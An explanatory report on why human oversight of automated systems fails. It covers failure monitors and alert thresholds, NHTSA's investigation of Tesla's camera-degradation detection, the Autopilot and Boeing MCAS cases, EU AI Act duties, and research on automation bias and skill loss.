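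Many tests are easier than real use because the unfamiliar images show quite different things from the familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) added a harder test, on which detectors did worse, that requires them to accept known objects in altered images, such as blurred ones, while still rejecting unknown objects. A car needs a similar skill, since it should not raise an alert in light drizzle but should still react to a lorry lying on its side.

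Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the difficulty is built into the usual approach. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs learns whichever features separate the two. If a picture of an aeroplane contains such a feature, the network may confidently label it a cat. Low confidence can simply mean that a familiar picture is ambiguous. The researchers found that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not remove the problem.

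Their criticism applies to detectors that take their signal from a classifier trained for another purpose. Engineers can instead train a monitor directly on images of fog and glare. It will probably do better in those conditions but, like a list, it may miss conditions that engineers didn't include, such as smoke.

### What moving the threshold costs

Each of these methods produces a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system raises an alert. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes and its cameras are degraded in 100 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the degraded minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,900. It gives 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, and it misses 10 degraded minutes. More than half of its alerts are false, even though both percentages sound good.

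The table shows what happens when the designers move the threshold, assuming the monitor's score follows one bell curve in normal minutes and another of the same width in degraded minutes.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Silent degraded minutes | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | 70 | 10 | 30 | 88% |
| Middle | 1% | 90 | 99 | 10 | 48% |
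| Low | 10% | 99 | 990 | 1 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 20 more degraded minutes but adds 89 false alerts, or between four and five per extra minute caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches nine more but adds 891 false alerts, or 99 per extra minute. The second change is worth making only if missing a degraded minute is at least 99 times as bad as a false alert. Drivers who hear 990 false alerts may also start to ignore the true ones, which makes the comparison harder.

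The monitor in this example is also very good by research standards, with an AUROC of about 0.995. Under the same assumptions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would raise nearly 1,500 false alerts while catching the same 90 minutes.

Test figures can overstate the share of alerts that are true if degraded conditions are more common in the test than on the road. At the middle setting, 99% of alerts would be true in a test where half the minutes are degraded, but only 8% would be true if 10 minutes in 10,000 were degraded. Counting the degraded minutes that triggered an alert also doesn't measure how early the alert came, so an alert one second before a crash would count as a success.

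### Abstaining and handing over

A system that detects trouble can abstain, which means passing the decision to a person. If the pedestrian detector described earlier abstained on all 200 images with glare, its errors would fall from 169 to 49 and its error rate from 1.7% to 0.5%. A person would then have to judge 2% of the images. On the road where 30% of scenes have glare, that share would rise to 30%, so abstaining creates more work for the person in the conditions where the system performs worst.

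When software that sorts documents abstains, it takes up some of an analyst's time. A car keeps moving while it waits for the driver, so its designers need a fallback, such as slowing down as soon as the monitor detects trouble. Drivers can start to resume control only once they know they must, and how long they then take is a separate question.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public record of a monitor failing on the road comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with radar, but in mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone. It also sent its cars a software update with a degradation detection function, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. According to Electrek, Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to talk Musk out of removing the radar because rain or sun could blind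 the cameras and cause crashes.

On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four reports of crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving engaged. One of the crashes killed Johna Story, a 71-year-old pedestrian. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* recounts that she had got out of a vehicle on an Arizona highway in November 2023 to help direct traffic around an earlier collision when a Tesla Model Y hit her at high speed. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case was settled on undisclosed terms.

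Police did not charge the Tesla driver because the sun was in the driver's eyes, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Glare had also contributed to the earlier collision. This weakens the usual case for a human backup, which assumes the person can see what the machine has missed. When glare blinds both the driver and the system, an alert is useful only if it comes early enough for the car to slow down.

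By March 2026 the investigators had found nine such crashes, including the fatal one. The alerts were absent or came immediately before impact. In Tesla's answers, NHTSA found more crashes in which the system missed the degradation or warned too late. In each of these, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same cameras supplied both the driving software and the monitor, so one bad image could make both fail.

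Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not expect it to make a difference in the other six, even though it was designed with hindsight. These figures don't give the update's success rate, because all nine cases ended in a crash and nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitor warned a driver in time.

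On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA said its concern extends to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it is examining six more recent incidents. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters, a recall requires an engineering analysis first. An analysis can end without a recall.

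### What a maker should be able to state

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Anyone who buys or approves a system with a monitor could adapt the technical ones in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which ask for:

- the conditions that the system cannot recognise
- the conditions that it recognises and keeps driving in, and those in which it disengages, with the severity at which it does so
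- the time from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- the time from recognition to an alert, and to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the time from the alert to disengagement, and any braking or steering before it
- the distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the alert threshold, with counts of true alerts, false alerts, misses and correct silences
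- the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust

The intervals matter because they come out of the driver's time budget. If a hazard is *d* metres ahead and the car is travelling at *v* metres per second, the driver has

*d*/*v* − (time to recognise) − (time from recognition to alert)

seconds left when the alert sounds. Suppose a stopped car is 150 metres ahead in a dust cloud, and the monitor takes 2 seconds to recognise the dust and another half-second to give an alert. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the driver has 2.5 seconds. At half that speed the driver has 7.5 seconds, three times as long, which is a strong reason to slow the car at the first sign of trouble.

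A very short list of conditions that the system cannot recognise may, like a test report without failures, reflect a weak search.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the choice of threshold. The agency asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Quieter alerts make false alarms less annoying but also make real ones easier to overlook. The agency has not said that the change to the alert contributed to any of the crashes.

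Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras in the conditions of the nine crashes. Electrek, which has seen only the title, infers that the document shows radar detecting what cameras miss.

### Tesla's position and its replies

According to an article in The Independent on a separate investigation, Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene. This accurately describes a Level 2 driver's duty, but it leaves drivers to judge when conditions are suitable for the system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) raised the possibility that drivers in the first four crashes did not know they had to make that judgment.

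The company also says that it has improved the hardware and software. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. A year later, according to MarketBeat, Musk said on a call that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the agency's filings refer to older vehicles. Transport Topics reported the same call differently, saying that Tesla had changed the cameras on the older vehicles themselves. In July 2026 the agency was still asking Tesla to identify the cars with the photon-counting update and provide the tests behind it.

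Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the radar document, alert design and reducing false alarms. The answer about conditions that the system cannot recognise was still due in August. News coverage up to 5 December 2026 mentions no recall over reduced visibility and no published reply.

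Tesla may well have replied in confidence. In December 2024 it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's concern is reasonable for source code and alert thresholds. A list of the conditions that the system cannot recognise would be worth much less to a competitor, and drivers need it to know when to watch the road without expecting a warning.

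## Telling users what the system cannot do

To benefit from test results, drivers need a description of when the system errs that is simple enough to use while driving. "The cameras work poorly when the sun is ahead" is simple enough. A table of failure rates is too much to remember at the wheel, and a driver told to "always pay attention" doesn't learn when to expect trouble.

### Why predictable errors matter

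Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people form such a picture. They built a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI adviser called Marvin labeled each one as defective or not. The player could accept the label or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. They made the rule for defects random, so players could profit only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

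If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its label earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. If Marvin is right on 80% of objects, a player who accepts every label breaks even, while a player who knows that Marvin errs only on small circles accepts the other 80% of labels and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Marvin is equally accurate in both cases, so the second player's profit comes entirely from knowing where Marvin errs.

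The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game. Players scored higher when one rule described all the errors (say, red squares) than when two did (red squares and small circles). They generally scored lower when the objects had more features.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In versions where Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule, though not on all of them, the share of players who chose correctly rose with practice towards 100%. In another version, Marvin also erred on 15% of the objects outside the rule, and the share stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this difference, because accepting a label outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent in that version, instead of 4.

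The game made learning easier than it is in most real work, since players found out after every object whether they had chosen well. Even so, one worker needed about 45 rounds to work out that Marvin failed on small circles, having first thought it failed only on the red ones. Drivers cannot safely use this kind of trial and error to learn that a system fails on parked lorries. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, which probably removed some who tried and failed. Still, they sensibly advise developers that a slightly less accurate model can be the better choice if people can predict its errors.

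A simple pattern of failures may still surprise people if the system fails at things they find easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new tasks, each with a 50-cent reward for success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not significant.

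Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate strange errors if the pattern is clear, but the two patterns they used were about equally easy to notice, so they have yet to test this. Participants also lowered their bids less than the errors warranted. A drop in a tool's success rate from 90% to 50% lowers its value by 20 cents a task, from 45 to 25, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants' caution about money and doubts about their own prompts may explain some of the gap.

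### When an update moves the errors

What users have learned about a system's errors can become wrong when the software changes. Suppose Marvin labels 100 objects and errs on 20 small circles. A player who knows this accepts the other 80 labels and earns 320 cents. An update then corrects the errors on small circles but introduces errors on 10 red squares, raising accuracy from 80% to 90%. The player still rejects only the small circles, so she gains 280 cents from 70 correct labels but loses 160 cents on 10 wrong ones, earning 120 cents in total.

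Once the player learns the new rule, earnings rise to 360 cents. But the player loses 200 cents for every 100 objects spent confused, and the better model then recovers only 40 cents per 100 objects, so it takes 500 objects to make up for the first 100.

Researchers measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, the score is 70/80, or 87.5%. An update that halved the errors on small circles and added none elsewhere would also reach 90% accuracy, but its compatibility score would be 100%, and the player would lose nothing by following the old rule.

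*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports this effect with real players. After an incompatible update, teams did worse than teams that kept the older, less accurate model, while a compatible update improved their results. Retraining a model on more data could produce surprisingly low compatibility. Developers can add a penalty for new errors during training, though this lowers accuracy somewhat.

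An incompatible update may still be justified if it fixes deadly errors, but users then need to know what got worse, so release notes should list that as well as the improvements.

### Manuals and training

The evidence that manuals help drivers is mixed. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which a system manual did not help drivers take back control. *User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) found that drivers who studied a manual or an interactive tutorial understood and operated a system better than drivers who received only general information.

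The time available to decide may explain the difference. In simulator studies by Zhang and colleagues, drivers with more than about 3.5 seconds to decide came close to the best choice given the system's accuracy. With less time, they tended to avoid a collision whatever the system suggested. A limit that a driver has to recall and reason about is therefore most useful before an emergency, when the driver is deciding whether to switch the system on.

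Most drivers get no training in using driver assistance. Kahn and colleagues describe people who get the system because it comes with a new car and learn what it can do as they go, sometimes from software update notes, with no exam afterward. Drivers can form mistaken ideas after only a few encounters, and at least one study found that experience with a capable system raised people's trust in other systems that might be less capable. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding.

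*AI Mismatches* (2025), a review of AI product concepts, found several that gave users little or no information about error conditions, in some cases deliberately, to stop people gaming the system. It may make sense to hide a fraud detector's error conditions from the people it screens, but not from the staff who check its output.

Short descriptions of where a system fails have worked better than general instruction. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested them with 225 people who classified reviews, satellite images and birds with an AI's help. Telling people how the AI performed on particular kinds of case could raise joint accuracy, because they caught more of its failures and relied on it more where it was strong.

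### Explanations and displays of confidence

Telling people how a system works is different from telling them when it fails, and it can backfire. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026) gave 48 people a writing assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some first read a description of what the assistant did, and others read how it worked. Those who read how it worked understood the system better and found it more usable, but their cover letters contained more grammatical errors. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people who understand a system better may still oversee it poorly.

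Explanations of individual answers can also lead people to rely too much on a system. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*), 308 people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations supporting the chatbot's answers made people rely on them more, even when the answers were wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers without making the answers more accurate.

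An explanation helps when it gives the user something to check. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, 2026) found that transcripts of the original speech could help users judge when a translation was wrong. A fluent justification from the model that produced the answer doesn't give users such independent evidence.

Live displays of confidence are more promising, provided the confidence is calibrated for the current conditions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. In a driving simulator, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) showed some of their 59 drivers a running display of how well the car could cope with snow. Those drivers took control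 faster when they needed to, but they also spent less time looking at the road. They were apparently watching the display instead, which is dangerous if it still shows that the car is coping during a silent failure.

### What Tesla told drivers about Autopilot

*Benavides v. Tesla* gives a detailed account of what one driver believed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, reached for it and went through a T-junction at 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

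According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that detecting stop signs was his job, but that he expected it to stop for a parked car. He knew his general duty but was wrong about the specific limit that mattered.

The manual on the Tesla's touchscreen restricted Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads. Each time drivers engaged it, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel. About a minute before the crash, it displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while McGee pressed the accelerator. But the car let him use Autosteer on a two-lane county road, which in effect contradicted the manual. Tesla also recorded that the car had locked him out of the feature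 23 times in three months for inattention, but gave him no further training.

Stempel (2025) reported that the judge allowed a failure-to-warn claim to go to trial, partly because drivers might have struggled to learn the risks from the touchscreen manual. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. This was the first federal jury verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the judge upheld it in February 2026.

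Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that he might have been distracted even without Autopilot, so the verdict does not establish that a better warning would have prevented the crash. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the award or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

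In December 2025, the California DMV announced that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's marketing had also described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to avoid the dealer suspension.

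Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving, and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. The agency closed the matter on 17 February 2026 without a suspension. According to Carscoops (2026), Tesla also discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada.

Four days before the agency closed the matter, Tesla sued to overturn the finding. *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features "without seeing clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous. That may well be true, but McGee had understood the disclaimer and still misjudged what the car could do.

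A system's name can also undermine a disclaimer. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey that asked about 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The survey measured first impressions, not owners' beliefs, but those impressions may influence what owners later believe.

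### What Boeing left out

Pilots train far more than drivers do, but training can cover only what the maker discloses. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

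Boeing got the regulator to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, links the omission to Boeing's aim of sparing airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew older 737s. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS.

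Boeing's technical rationale for the omission was that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabiliser, a known fault that crews already knew how to stop with two cut-out switches. A manual that describes every function can also make the important ones harder to find. But the argument depended on crews recognising the fault, and Boeing assumed that they would respond within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

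In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's tests for the hazard analysis had simulated the nose-down movement by itself. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had several apparent problems to diagnose at once and did not respond as the analysis had assumed.

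After the first crash, Boeing and the regulator sent out instructions describing the symptoms and the switches. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. They restored electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A bulletin was a poor substitute for practising the failure with all its alarms. Makers should rehearse the whole situation with ordinary users before relying on them to respond, and tell existing users plainly when a familiar product now behaves differently.

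### What the European AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) turns some of this into law for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to supply clear instructions for use that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also cover how to interpret the output, the arrangements for human oversight and any changes the provider planned in advance.

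Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. Amendments agreed in May 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

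The duties have little direct force in driving, weapons or intelligence analysis, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes and leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law. Buyers in these fields can still use its articles as a checklist. But it is hard to verify that users are aware of automation bias, and neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a provider to test whether users have understood the instructions.

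### A statement of limits on one page

Suppose a company sells Wayfarer, an invented Level 2 system for delivery vans that relies on the pedestrian detector described earlier. Its statement for drivers could read:

> You are the driver whenever Wayfarer 4.1 is on, and it can miss people without warning you. Switch it off if you cannot count seven lamp posts ahead (about 200 metres), because in thicker fog it missed 40 of 100 pedestrians. Also switch it off in rain after dark, where we have not tested it, and in heavy rain, on unlit streets after dark, or above 50 km/h, because we did not design it for these conditions. Slow down and be ready to brake when the sun is low and ahead, because we have tested this only 40 times and it could miss as many as 7 people in 100. Do the same beside parked cars. This version is worse than 4.0 at detecting people who step out from between them, missing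 12 of 200 in staged tests where 4.0 missed 4. In its best conditions, Wayfarer missed 3 of 3,000 pedestrians in clear daylight and 6 of 600 on dry, lit streets at night. It warns you if dirt or snow covers the camera, but it does not warn you about glare or fog. If conditions change while you are driving, hold the wheel, brake if you need to, then press OFF.

The statement describes conditions that a driver can see through the windscreen and gives an action for each. It includes numbers only to justify an action or to show where the system is strong. The company keeps the full test table for buyers and regulators. If the van can detect rain and darkness, its software should also keep the system from engaging in them, so that the van's behaviour matches the statement.

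### Testing whether users have understood

A signature or a ticked box shows only that somebody received the page. The company would do better to test whether users can predict failures. It could give the page to 60 ordinary drivers and, a week later, show them 20 short clips filmed from the driver's seat. Ten would show conditions in which drivers should act, according to the page, and ten would show conditions in which Wayfarer works well. For each clip, the driver would choose between using the system normally and taking action.

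A driver passes by answering at least nine of the first ten clips correctly and at least eight of the others. Someone who guesses has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. Someone who distrusts the system everywhere gets the first ten right but fails on the others. They should fail, because they have not learned where the system errs.

A second group of 60 drivers should take the same test after receiving only the ordinary manual. If they do as well as the first group, reading the page did not help. The company should also check the results for each clip separately. If 20 of the 60 drivers who read the page think that Wayfarer works in low sun, the likely problem is the wording, the name or the display rather than the drivers.

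The company should then test some of the drivers under the same conditions in a simulator, without warning, because people who understand a system do not always catch its errors. It can record whether they slow down when the sun appears and how many seconds they take. Passing does not show that a driver will stay attentive over a long shift, since even one who knows every limit may stop watching the road. When version 4.2 again changes where the errors occur, the company will need new clips, and drivers who passed on 4.1 will need to retake the test.

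## Why people stop checking, and what restores checking

A driver can know exactly where a system fails and still not be watching when it does. Oversight can fail for several reasons, which need different remedies. Failures may be too rare to hold anyone's attention, or other work may seem more urgent. The machine's answer can sway the person who should be judging it, and the skill needed to catch a mistake can fade.

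### Rare failures are hard to watch for

People search less thoroughly for things they seldom find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

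Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. If supervisors missed errors at these rates, cutting a machine's error rate from 10% to 1% would lower the rate of uncaught errors from 1.6% to 0.3%. The machine would make a tenth as many errors, but the number that get past supervisors would fall only about fivefold.

People also get worse at detecting failures the longer they watch. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, adds that people who work with systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. They have almost no reason to expect one from their own experience.

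### Attention moves to other work

Most people who supervise automation have other tasks too. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software watched four gauges and corrected faults. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but warned them that the software was not fully reliable and that they had to catch any fault it missed.

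The gauges showed 16 faults every ten minutes. The software always caught 14 of them for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

Participants whose software alternated between good and poor performance soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose software was constantly good or constantly poor caught far fewer. The rarity of faults cannot explain this difference, because the poor version missed seven every ten minutes. The researchers suggest that people who see a machine behave consistently form an early opinion of it and stop revising it. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the alternating group.

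Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two such experiments with 40 people. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. The problem depended on competition from other tasks, since participants who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability.

People who know a system well can still stop checking it. After testing Autopilot in 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, wrote in an email quoted by Kahn and colleagues that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy people may also stop tracking how reliable a machine is and rely on an earlier impression, though its experiment gave participants only one task. If so, a supervisor with a heavy workload would be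 slow to notice that a system had become less reliable.

### A machine's answer anchors judgment

People can also examine the evidence themselves and still misjudge it because they have seen the machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of images when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell further among the least experienced, from 80% to 20%.

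People also stop checking the output of chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan written cases to diagnose, with advice from a chatbot that they were free to ignore. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output. Doctors who received only sound advice scored about 85%, while those who received errors in half of the cases scored about 73%.

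### Who follows AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how reliance varies with experience of AI. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

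Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They suggest that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate both it and their own understanding, and people who know a lot rely on it more appropriately.

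The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than this suggests, because a change of answer counts whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, and guessing would give 2.5. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to take advice from a tested system. The high end of the curve is based on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below a third of the maximum. The survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that anyone's reliance changes as they learn.

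Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but this description barely affected the civilians.

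The researchers think military training may explain the result but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, though the result held after the researchers adjusted for this. In addition, the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The doctors' results are a reason not to assume that a course on AI is enough.

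### Skill fades without practice

A supervisor who notices a failure may no longer be able to do the work. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

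The degree of automation seems to affect how well people cope when it fails. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with people's performance. More automation went with better performance on routine work (average correlation 0.51) but worse performance when people had to work by hand after the automation failed (−0.34). The harm was most likely when a system went from analysing information to choosing an action. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, similarly found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated of three aids.

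In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They added their own study of licensed nuclear operators to those four and found no consistent pattern across the five. Their operators were more aware of the plant's state when more of the work was automated. This is a fair warning against applying the averages to professionals. But only one of the five studies measured how well people took over after a failure, so the objection mostly shows how little anyone has tested this with professionals.

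### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots had to fly by hand, at night, at 35,000 feet.

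The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, and holding the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady would have kept it flying in the meantime. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The warning later stopped because the measured speed was too low for the computer to accept, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

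The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, found in its final report (2012) that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They may therefore never have had these skills, so practice at low altitude would not necessarily have preserved them. The accident also fits Bainbridge's point that an operator who takes over without warning has to act before understanding what is wrong.

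In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Manual practice should therefore include working out what has gone wrong.

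### What a second check is worth

If a machine errs in a share *e* of cases and a person catches a share *c* of its errors, the share of errors left is

*e*(1 − *c*).

Two reviewers can both appear as "human review" on an organisation chart but reduce errors by very different amounts. If a system has a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lowers it to 0.1%, while one who catches a third lowers it only to 0.67%.

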